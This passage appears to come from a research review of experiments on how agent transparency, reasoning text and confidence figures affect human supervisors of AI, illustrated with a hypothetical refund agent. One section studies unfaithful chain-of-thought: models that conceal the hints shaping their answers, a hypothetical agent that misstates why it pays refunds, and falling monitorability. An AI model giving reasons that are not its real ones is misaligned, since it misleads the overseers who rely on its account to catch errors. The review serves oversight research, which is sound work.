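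At these rates, how often people choose the correct plan depends on how often the agent is right. If it is right 75% of the time, people with the basic display would choose the correct plan in about 71% of missions, compared with 75% if they accepted every recommendation. People who are also shown the agent's reasons would reach 82%, and people with the full display 87%.

If the agent were right 95% of the time and people behaved exactly as before, a person with the full display would stop about 40 of the 50 wrong plans in 1,000 missions, but would also reject about 105 right ones. This may be worthwhile if a wrong plan loses a vehicle and a rejected plan causes only a short delay. In practice, people would probably reject fewer plans from such a reliable agent, so they would approve more of the right plans and more of the wrong ones.

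Mercado and colleagues also made the task easier by making sure the information that supported the agent's recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendations were wrong. By contrast, an agent that has misread a customer's message will repeat the misreading in its reasons.

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen and separated uncertainty from the other projections. Their simplest display included reasons. People again performed best with the fullest display, and their workload did not rise, according to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*. But this time they took significantly longer to decide, presumably because they had more to read. In an early account of the study, people also rated the display with uncertainty as the least usable, although the account did not report whether the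 difference was significant.

Each uncertainty statement in that study described something the agent didn't know, such as how long a search would take, and then what it had assumed instead, such as that the missing man would be found quickly. The assumption is particularly useful to a supervisor, who can compare it with what he or she knows about the terrain.

Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that performance in the squad-robot and IMPACT experiments "consistently" improved as agents became more transparent. This describes the IMPACT results well. It describes the squad-robot results less well, because those studies mainly measured what people understood, the last layer added nothing, and the early study found no clear benefit to understanding.

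### When one more detail undoes the benefit

A third set of Army studies shows that a single line of text can change these results. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues had people guide a three-vehicle convoy with help from an agent called RoboLeader, which sometimes suggested a different route. The participants also had other work, including watching for threats and answering messages from their commander, so they had good reason to let the agent decide.

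One group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change of route. A second also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third saw the reason and the age of the information, such as one hour. In the first experiment, people knew about events on their current route but knew nothing about the alternative.

The group that saw the reason accepted fewer wrong recommendations than the group that saw none. Adding the age of the report cancelled that benefit. The groups did not differ in how many recommendations they wrongly rejected. Wright and colleagues attribute the result to ambiguity, since participants couldn't tell whether fog reported an hour ago had lifted or thickened. The extra detail seems to have encouraged them to leave the decision to the agent rather than check more carefully.

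Of the three groups, the one that performed best trusted the agent least and rated the system least usable. Buçinca and colleagues found the same mismatch between ratings and performance.

In the second experiment, participants also received information about the alternative route. The agent's reasons now had little effect overall, perhaps because people could compare the routes for themselves. Showing the age of the report still seemed to do harm, since people who saw it decided faster and performed worse. When the agent gave reasons, people who described themselves as less inclined to depend on automation did better than those more inclined to.

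The refund agent's display could mislead the supervisor in the same way. It might accurately show that the agent checked an hour ago for earlier refunds on the order, but the supervisor couldn't tell from that whether a colleague has refunded anything since. It would be better for the agent to check again just before asking for approval and report the result.

Forecasts can also worsen performance. In a 2015 experiment by Wright and others, which Bhaskara reviews, people chose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot while trying to save fuel and battery power. They used more fuel when the display gave reasons and predicted each route's effect on total resources than when it gave only reasons.

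### Better at accepting, no better at rejecting

Researchers in Australia have since run a series of experiments on a similar vehicle-planning task, with more decisions per person. They report separately how people treat right and wrong advice.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested 131 undergraduates on 200 missions each. In every mission, they chose between two uninhabited vehicles. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect it. Each mission weighted these factors differently, and conditions such as rain could change their values. A decision aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Participants had up to 25 seconds to decide, then learned whether they and the aid had been right.

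For half of the missions, the display showed only how much weight the aid gave to each factor. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the aid considered better on each factor, which conditions it had taken into account and how it had adjusted the figures. The aid made mistakes by overlooking a condition or miscalculating its effect. Participants could see both kinds of mistake on the fuller display. For example, if the aid had overlooked rain across a vehicle's path, the rain symbol was missing from its chart. In a tenth of the cases where the aid was right, it had made a mistake that didn't affect the choice, so rejecting every recommendation that contained a mistake would have meant rejecting some correct ones.

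With the fuller display, people accepted correct recommendations more often, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more. But they rejected wrong recommendations no more often than before, even though the evidence of the error was now on the screen.

Overall, the fuller display improved their ability to tell right advice from wrong in the statistical sense, which researchers call *sensitivity*. It also increased their *bias*, which here means a general leaning towards agreement. This combination may not help a supervisor whose main job is to stop errors. Suppose 10 out of 100 refunds are wrong. With a basic display, a supervisor approves 80 of the 90 right refunds and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. With a fuller display, the supervisor approves 86 right ones and still approves 5 wrong ones. If delaying a right refund costs the shop $20 and approving a wrong one costs $200, the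 fuller display saves $120 in delays, but the shop still loses $1,000 to errors.

Tatasciore and colleagues found a similar pattern in two earlier experiments from the same series, one of which gave people a second task and the other of which put them under time pressure. In both, people agreed with the aid more readily when its display was more transparent. Bhaskara and colleagues ran another vehicle-planning experiment in 2021. With the more transparent display, people rejected fewer wrong recommendations and were worse at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones.

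The aid's reliability may explain some of this. Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants before each block of missions how reliable the aid would be. When reliability was low, the more transparent display reduced underreliance, and people also rejected wrong advice more often. When reliability was high, the display did not reduce overreliance. The researchers suggest that people may not have looked closely at the extra information once they expected the aid to be right.

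If so, their behaviour roughly follows the rule that a check is worth making when *p* × *d* × *L* exceeds *c*. As the agent becomes more reliable, *p* falls and careful reading is less worthwhile. A more informative display may increase *d* for people who study it, but it gives them no new reason to study it. It may even discourage them from studying it if a detailed chart looks like proof that the agent has done the work properly.

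Three further vehicle-planning experiments show other limits to the benefit of transparency. In one from 2023, people with the more transparent display checked less and decided faster, but were no more accurate. In one from 2025, transparency helped only when the aid also made a recommendation. In another from 2025, it helped only people with better control of attention, the ability to concentrate and to switch between tasks when necessary. A display that helps on average in a test could therefore still fail to help many of the people who have to use it.

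### Scripted agents and fixed choices

In these experiments, the researchers decided in advance when the agent would be wrong, and usually how. This makes the comparison between displays fair, but it also makes the supervisor's task simpler than supervising a working agent, which could affect the results.

One simplification in IMPACT is its fixed set of options. When Plan A was wrong, rejecting it meant choosing Plan B, which was right. The experiment therefore can't measure how often people step in and then make a wrong correction of their own.

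The tasks were also short and separate, so a bad choice in one mission did not affect the next. A 25-second choice between two vehicles doesn't test whether a person can return after forty minutes and find an early mistake in a long history. A layout that works for one decision might be unreadable after a hundred steps.

Participants in the 2024 study also received a wrong recommendation in a quarter of missions and learned immediately when they had missed one. This gave them good reason to stay alert and many chances to learn how the aid usually failed. A supervisor whose agent makes one error a month, with no signal that it happened, has less of both, so these experiments may understate overreliance at work.

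Most participants were students with a few minutes or hours of training. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that novices probably differ from experts in skill and motivation, and that their task lacked the complexity and competing demands of real vehicle management. Experts might find the errors more easily, and might also be more confident that they don't need the extra information.

### Ship's navigators and nuclear operators

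A few studies have tested professionals in more realistic settings. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) gave 34 ship's navigators 16 traffic situations, with four levels of transparency. They varied the complexity of the traffic and measured the navigators' situation awareness, workload and performance.

Tatasciore and colleagues count this experiment among those with experts that have generally supported transparency, but they also take it as a reason for designers to be careful where decisions are urgent, as in navigation. In the refund shop, reading takes up the supervisor's time, but on a ship's bridge, another vessel keeps approaching while the navigator reads, so the loss from a late decision can grow the longer the reading takes. A layer that improves understanding could still be a mistake if the navigator doesn't have time to use it.

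Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) ran three studies in nuclear control-room simulators. Participants supervised automation that was already running and had to follow what it was doing and intervene if necessary, rather than choose between Plan A and Plan B. This is closer to the work of a person watching an agent than most of the laboratory tasks are.

The first two studies concerned automation of individual plant components. Transparency is fairly easy to apply there, because a display can show a controller's goal and its latest action. The third study concerned automation of procedures, the sequences of steps that a crew would otherwise carry out. Tatasciore and colleagues conclude more generally that building transparency into a whole system of work can change people's roles, the division of tasks and how a team works together, which can affect performance in unexpected ways.

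A screen that gives operators more information could still leave them knowing less about what their colleagues are thinking. Operators who carry out a procedure together talk about each step, and may notice when someone has misunderstood the situation. If a screen announces the steps instead, they may talk less. This example is hypothetical, but agents that take over whole workflows raise the same difficulty. When a shop has an agent handle its refunds, the staff's work changes as well as the information they see.

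In a full simulator, it is also hard to vary only the amount of transparency, because a new display may change how the crew divides its attention. A designer can learn more about real work from studies with experts, but is less certain which feature of the display caused the result.

### Why the reviews disagree

Reviewers have reached different conclusions from this evidence. Bhaskara found that showing the agent's reasons generally improved performance, but that adding further layers did not reliably do so. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, a systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) and a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) found that greater transparency can be associated with more accurate use of automation, without slowing people down or increasing their workload. Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies did not establish that transparency improves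 performance on average.

These conclusions can both be true. A review can correctly find that transparency can help because it did so in several experiments, while a meta-analysis estimates the average effect across experiments. A display that helps in one setting and harms in another supports the review's finding but may bring the average close to zero.

The experiments that reported both kinds of decision show how much an average could hide.

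| What the researchers added to the display | Accepting right advice | Rejecting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT, first experiment: reasons | Better | Better |
| IMPACT, first experiment: projections and uncertainty | Almost no change | Better |
| RoboLeader, first experiment: reasons | No clear change | Better |
| RoboLeader, first experiment: age of the report | No clear change | Worse |
| Tatasciore and colleagues: the aid's assessments, the conditions it considered and its calculations | Better | No clear change |

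If a reviewer combines the two columns into one accuracy score, the result depends heavily on how often the agent in each experiment was wrong. Some studies had no accuracy score. The squad-robot experiments mainly measured understanding, and the soldiers' route task measured fuel and battery use. A reviewer has to decide which of these measures count as performance, and that decision alone could change the answer.

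The word "transparency" also covers different treatments. Bhaskara's "high transparency" category includes a statement of uncertainty in one study, a forecast of resources in another and the age of a fog report in a third, so an average of their effects is hard to interpret. Experiments whose simplest display gives only a recommendation also have more room to find a benefit than those whose simplest display already gives reasons, like that of Stowers and colleagues.

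Ten studies is a small number, and some experiments in this field are very small. Groups of 15 people, as in the early squad-robot study, can easily be too small to detect a moderate effect. Rajabiyazdi's result therefore doesn't show that transparency has no effect, but designers can't assume that adding another layer will help, and have to test the particular display with the people who will use it.

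## Experiments on showing the agent's reasons

The vehicle and ship displays showed the agent's reasons as one layer among several. Other researchers have tested the effect of showing reasons alone, mostly with an AI that gives a single answer. Reasons often made people agree with the AI more, whether or not it was right. They helped people catch errors mainly when checking the reasons took much less work than doing the task themselves.

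### Three things called a rationale

A rationale can list the *factors* behind one decision. The refund agent's display, for example, might list "damaged in transit" and "regular customer". In experiments with text, software often highlights the words that counted most towards the AI's answer.

A *contrastive* explanation gives the reason for choosing one option over another. The refund agent, for example, might write that it chose a refund over a replacement because the machine is out of stock.

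The word can also mean the text that a language model produces before its answer, often called its *chain of thought*. Producing this text tends to improve the model's answers, so it serves only partly as an explanation. It can be long and full of false starts. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary instead.

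### Do explanations improve joint decisions?

Several early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out a problem with this evidence in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* In one of those studies, people recognised fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with an AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. People would have improved just by agreeing with the AI more often, so the gain doesn't show that explanations helped them judge its advice.

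Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers, some of whom did not pass the screening questions. In two of the tasks, one with beer reviews and one with book reviews, participants decided whether each of 50 reviews was mostly positive or negative. The third task was 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions. In pilot tests, unaided people scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the law school questions.

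For each task, one group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw reasons, either for the AI's answer alone or for its two most likely answers. The reasons were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews, and short arguments that one of the researchers prepared for the law school questions. Each group had about 100 people, who earned more for accurate answers and learned after each answer whether it was right.

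On the beer reviews, unaided people in the main study scored 82%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, which was also better than the AI alone. People who also saw reasons for the AI's answer scored 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reasons didn't significantly improve scores on the other two tasks either. On the reviews, reasons chosen by a human expert did no better than those the software produced.

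These totals combine two opposite effects. Reasons for the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and law school questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, the reasons improved performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on book reviews, and so learned to rely on it less.

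Adding reasons to the AI's confidence score helped people little. Because the comparison group already had that score, the experiment doesn't show how much reasons would help a person without it.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) suggests why explanations often make no difference. People weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of getting the answer right, not always consciously. If checking takes about as much effort as doing the task, many will just agree with the AI. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only when it makes checking considerably easier.

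Five studies with 731 people in total tested this with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the true one 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted route from the start to the exit it had chosen. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. A person could therefore check the answer by looking along the route for a crossed wall, without solving the maze.

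The first study compared mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in the small and medium mazes. In the large ones, where finding the exit unaided was hardest, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers.

The second study gave some people the same route written out as directions ("left, left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted line, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. In the third study, one group saw a line that turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong answer, but it had only 15 people.

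In the fourth study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when each maze they got right earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. In the fifth study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

This account can explain the results of Bansal and colleagues. The explanations in their experiments made the AI's answers more persuasive but no easier to check. A worker has to read a beer review to check whether a few highlighted words represent it fairly, and by then the worker has done the task. Similarly, a reader who is given an argument for one answer to a logic question still has to work through the question.

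A good rationale can therefore make a check easier as well as more likely to find an error. If the refund agent writes only that the shop's rules allow the refund, the supervisor still has to look up the rules. If it quotes the relevant rule next to the proposed €240, the supervisor can see within seconds that the rule requires a photograph.

The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because the explanation for every wrong answer contained a visible mistake. An agent's rationale for a wrong decision may not contain one. For example, the refund agent could quote the right rule and apply it correctly, but to the wrong order.

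The account could also be used to explain almost any explanation's failure after the fact. For example, perhaps people in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues missed the aid's visible errors because noticing an absent rain symbol took too much effort. To make a prediction, researchers have to measure how much effort checking takes before they see whether the explanation worked.

### The average across 106 experiments

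*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper reports each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. People with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

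Neither explanations nor confidence displays significantly changed either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers give less attention to these features and more to the type of task, how people and AI divide it, and which of them is better at it.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

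The lack of an average effect from explanations is compatible with the maze results. Like the averages in the transparency reviews, this average can combine opposite effects, in this case from explanations that make checking easy and explanations that don't. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that explanations might work differently with different types of AI but had too few studies to test this.

The same researchers have since built a version that AI agents update automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People working with an AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

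This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (*p* = 0.002). This is weak evidence that explanations improve supervision, because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. The gains could also come from people agreeing more often with a capable AI, the problem Bansal and colleagues found in the early studies.

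### Reading a model's reasoning text

Palod and colleagues tested how reading a language model's reasoning affects people's judgements of its answers. The participants were high school graduates, in five groups of 25, and the questions came from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Most participants could follow the subject but could not easily solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

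| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who read the full reasoning text accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones. This does not fit well with Palod and colleagues' conclusion that such text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The one-sided argument fits that conclusion better because it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. These differences are uncertain. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is about seven judgements, and the main results include no significance tests.

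Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. When they found the full reasoning text helpful, they judged 87% of the answers right, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they didn't find it helpful, they judged only 36% of the answers right, and 67% of their judgements were correct. Unconvincing reasoning may therefore be a useful warning that an answer is wrong, even though people can't rely on an answer just because its reasoning is convincing.

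*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that showing people an AI's reasoning made them agree with it more, even when they had a good reason to doubt it. Detailed reasoning raised agreement from 88.7% to 90.7%. Participants were then given a relevant fact about each case and told that the AI didn't have it. Agreement fell, but reasoning still raised it from 77.3% to 81.7%. Brief reasoning had almost the same effect as detailed reasoning. Reading an agent's reasons could therefore make a supervisor give less weight to facts the agent lacks, such as the courier's admission of damage.

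Some additions to an explanation counter this tendency. According to Palod and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, but sources and visible inconsistencies reduced their reliance on wrong ones. This is roughly what the cost-of-checking account predicts, since a reader can notice a contradiction without knowing the right answer.

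People can do well when their task is to find a mistake in the text. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people answers to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. The researchers planted one error in some answers, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and asked people to find the step that contained it.

| Format | Found the planted error | Reported an error where there was none | Preferred overall |
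|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A plan, followed by its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

The format that most people preferred, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst for finding errors. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Each error percentage comes from fewer than 50 judgements. The texts averaged about four steps, so the result may not hold for an agent's much longer text. The participants also knew they were looking for errors, whereas a supervisor with a queue of approvals may look less carefully.

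### Showing the case against the answer

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, showing people arguments for and against the answer was the only addition that clearly led them to accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones. Showing the full reasoning text resulted in the same overall accuracy, 60.4%, but only by improving their judgments of right answers.

Whether it is better for supervisors to read the full reasoning text or both arguments depends on how often the agent is wrong. In the earlier case, 10 of 100 refunds were wrong, delaying a right one cost $20, and paying a wrong one cost $200. At the rates in the experiment, mistakes by supervisors who read the full reasoning text would cost the shop about $1,530, compared with about $1,519 for those who read both arguments. If half of the refunds were wrong and supervisors behaved the same way, reading both arguments would be clearly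 better.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested a similar idea by showing some participants a language model's arguments for each of two possible answers. These participants moved about a third less towards the model's own guess, measured in log odds, than participants who saw no arguments. In an exploratory analysis, they were also more accurate when the model's guess was wrong. But overall, the arguments did not raise the probability people assigned to the correct answer.

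Bansal and colleagues had less success with a display that explained the alternative answer only when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy didn't improve.

These experiments tested something slightly different from an agent's account of an option it had considered and rejected. Palod and colleagues, for instance, had another language model write the arguments after DeepSeek R1 had answered. Such arguments can raise useful doubts, but a supervisor can't learn from them that the refund agent considered asking for a photograph and decided against it.

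### Faithfulness

An explanation is *faithful* if it states the reasons that actually produced the answer or action, whether or not those reasons are good. Suppose the refund agent pays quickly whenever a customer threatens to write a bad review, but says each time that the goods arrived damaged. A particular refund might still be correct under the shop's rules, but the supervisor would not learn about the threats and would be unprepared for a customer who makes one when their machine is undamaged.

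Nobody can simply read a model's real reasons and compare them with its text, so researchers look for indirect evidence. A common test works like this:

1. The researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B.
3. They keep the cases in which the model changes its answer to B, because the hint probably caused the change.
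4. They check whether the reasoning text mentions that the hint influenced the answer.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used this kind of test with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason at length, described the hint's influence in 59% of the cases where the hint affected its answer, while a comparable model without that training did so in 7%. Despite this large improvement, a supervisor reading R1's text would still have missed the hint's influence in about two out of five cases. Chua and Evans note that the test covers only one aspect of faithfulness.

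How often a model acknowledges a hint depends on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time, so a single percentage can't describe how faithful a model is. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary questions without hints. One sign is that a model answers "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a different argument each time.

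Unfaithful reasoning text can still affect the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted hints about an item into the models' reasoning text. The models normally included this item in over 99% of their answers, but after the hints, models from the Qwen family included it in fewer than 15%. The reasoning text therefore affected the answers, though it may not have fully explained them.

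A mistake in a model's written reasoning doesn't prove that its answer is wrong. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained a model on valid reasoning about school arithmetic and then checked its steps. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of its correct answers came with invalid reasoning. A supervisor who rejects every answer with a flawed explanation would therefore reject some correct answers. The researchers also warn that the model may have done useful reasoning internally even when its written reasoning is invalid.

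More recent research distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is how well someone can detect what matters about a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. *Lie to Me* explains that a text can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out important factors, and that models differ greatly in this respect. OpenAI reported lower monitorability for its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026.

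### Why reasons are still worth showing

A supervisor can spot a misunderstood task with little effort if the agent states its goal and assumptions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, misunderstood tasks were among the most common reasons for intervening. For example, a supervisor who reads that the refund agent is trying to "refund the machine bought in March" can notice that the customer never gave a date, which the final request for €240 would not reveal.

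The supervisor can often check a rationale's premises against the customer's message or the shop's records, even if the rationale is unfaithful. Whether the customer gave a date, for example, doesn't depend on what caused the agent to choose the March order. If a premise is false, the supervisor has a reason to investigate before approving.

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) asked nine experienced users how they looked for errors in a model's reasoning. Some started with the plan, others with key assumptions or results, and some looked for signs of difficulty such as repetition. They found long texts overwhelming and wanted shorter ones that highlighted the assumptions and turning points. They also checked claims with a web search or their own knowledge.

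Full reasoning text seems poorly suited to this kind of reading. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found DeepSeek R1's text harder to follow than correct reasoning steps generated by a separate algorithm. For the refund agent, a few lines might be enough: the complaint it is handling, the order it matched to the complaint, the rule it applied, and its decision not to ask for a photograph. Next to each line, the display could show the message, record or rule that would reveal whether it was wrong.

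Even a short rationale can make reviewers too confident, since they sometimes accept an agent's answer because its process looks reasonable. It also can't show them anything the agent left out, such as a customer's threat, or an earlier refund that the agent never looked up.

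## Experiments on showing how sure the agent is

A supervisor can read a confidence figure in about a second. A rationale takes longer, and the agent may leave out what matters most. A low figure can also alert the supervisor to an error that a persuasive rationale hides. In experiments, people rely on an AI more when it appears sure and less when it expresses doubt. This improves their decisions mainly when they have a way to resolve the doubt. The figure must also be trustworthy, but when researchers asked recent agents how likely they were to succeed, their estimates were usually far too high.

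### What a confidence figure must do

A good figure has to match reality on average. Suppose an agent marks 100 actions as 90% sure and gets 70 of them right. Its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. Agents give different figures for different actions, so researchers sort the actions into groups with similar confidence, measure the gap in each group and take a weighted average. The result is the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

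ECE = sum over all groups of (*n* / *N*) × |*conf* − *acc*|

Here *n* is the number of actions in a group, *N* is the total number of actions, *conf* is the group's average stated confidence and *acc* is the share the agent got right. If the agent states 60% confidence in another 100 actions and gets 60 right, that group has no gap, and the ECE across all 200 actions is 10 points. The formula uses only the size of each gap, so an ECE of 10 points can come from an agent that is overconfident, underconfident or a mixture of both.

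A good confidence figure also has to be higher for right actions than for wrong ones. An agent that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its figure is the same for right and wrong actions.

Researchers measure this second property with the *area under the curve* (AUC, also written AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right action has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. An agent that marks every right action at 99% and every wrong one at 95% has an AUC of 1, although it is badly overconfident about its mistakes.

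That agent is easier to fix than the one that always says 70%. Engineers with enough past cases can convert its figures into observed success rates. They can't do this for the other agent, because it gives the same figure for right and wrong actions. In the p × d × L test, calibration makes *p* correct on average, and a high AUC means the supervisor can tell which cases have a high *p*.

### Steps, results and requests

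A supervisor who sees an agent's confidence in each step may overestimate its chance of getting the whole task right. If an agent takes 30 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

Real steps are rarely independent. An agent may notice and repair a mistake, so multiplying the steps' probabilities can underestimate its chance of success. Or one early mistake may spoil every later step. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) cite such compounding errors and uncertainty from external tools as reasons why methods designed for single answers don't work well for agents. What counts as a right step can also be unclear. Hathidara (2026) notes in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that many routes can lead to the same goal, so several actions may be acceptable at each point.

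It therefore helps to separate the agent's confidence in a step, in the result and in its understanding of the request. The refund agent was 97% sure of its reading of the rules but only 55% sure which coffee machine the customer meant. If the two judgments are independent, the payment has about a 53% chance of being right, but a display that averaged the two figures would show 76%.

Supervisors may find it especially useful to know how sure an agent is that it understood the request, since misunderstood tasks and wrong directions were the most common reasons for intervening in the survey by Wu and colleagues. But recent experiments on agents have mostly measured confidence that the whole task will succeed. When that confidence is low, the supervisor can't tell whether the agent is unsure what to do or unsure that it can do it, and clarifying the request solves only the first problem.

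### Pilots with an icing aid

An aviation experiment found one of the clearest benefits of displaying confidence. Ice can make an aircraft stall, meaning its wings lose lift. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with software that helped them detect and handle icing. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the software was overall. The others saw its continually updated confidence in its own performance.

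The pilots who saw the software's confidence change had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the software's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working.

The last result is especially relevant to agents because a supervisor who has let an agent proceed can still stop it later, and a falling confidence figure might be a reason to reconsider. The pilots could also use the aircraft's response as evidence. They were professionals doing a realistic task, but with only 15 in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

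### When doubt doesn't lead to a better answer

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* that people can use an AI's confidence score sensibly without making better decisions. Their 72 participants used census data about a person, such as age, education and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They made their own prediction, then chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. Half of them saw a well-calibrated confidence score, worded as the number of times out of 10 that the AI was right about similar people.

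Without the AI's confidence score, participants relied on the AI about equally whether it was sure or unsure. With the score, they chose its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, even when they couldn't see the prediction before deciding whether to use it. But their final predictions were no more accurate than without the score.

The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. Participants scored 65% on their own and the AI scored 75%, and people were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence. When the displayed confidence was low, they had no better prediction to replace the AI's. When it was high, they usually agreed with the AI already.

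This may help explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average benefit from confidence displays across 106 experiments. It also suggests that when a display shows low confidence, it should give the supervisor a way to respond to it. If the refund display shows 55% and the supervisor can only approve or reject, with no way to ask the customer, the supervisor has to guess.

### Doubt in words

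Language models can also express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For one group, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another group, the phrases were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but". Participants could follow links or search the web.

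| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person doubt on half of the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal doubt on half of the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt clearly reduced people's agreement with the AI and improved their accuracy. A further analysis suggested that they were accepting fewer wrong answers. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Even with first-person doubt, people did no better than those who had no AI, so the phrases mostly undid the harm from an AI that was wrong half the time.

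Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the doubt did not indicate which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. Yet they were about equally accurate on both, at 76% and 74%, which suggests that the doubt helped by making them more cautious about the AI in general. If an agent is right 95% of the time, random expressions of doubt would mostly make the supervisor check correct work. People who saw first-person doubt were also less willing to use the system.

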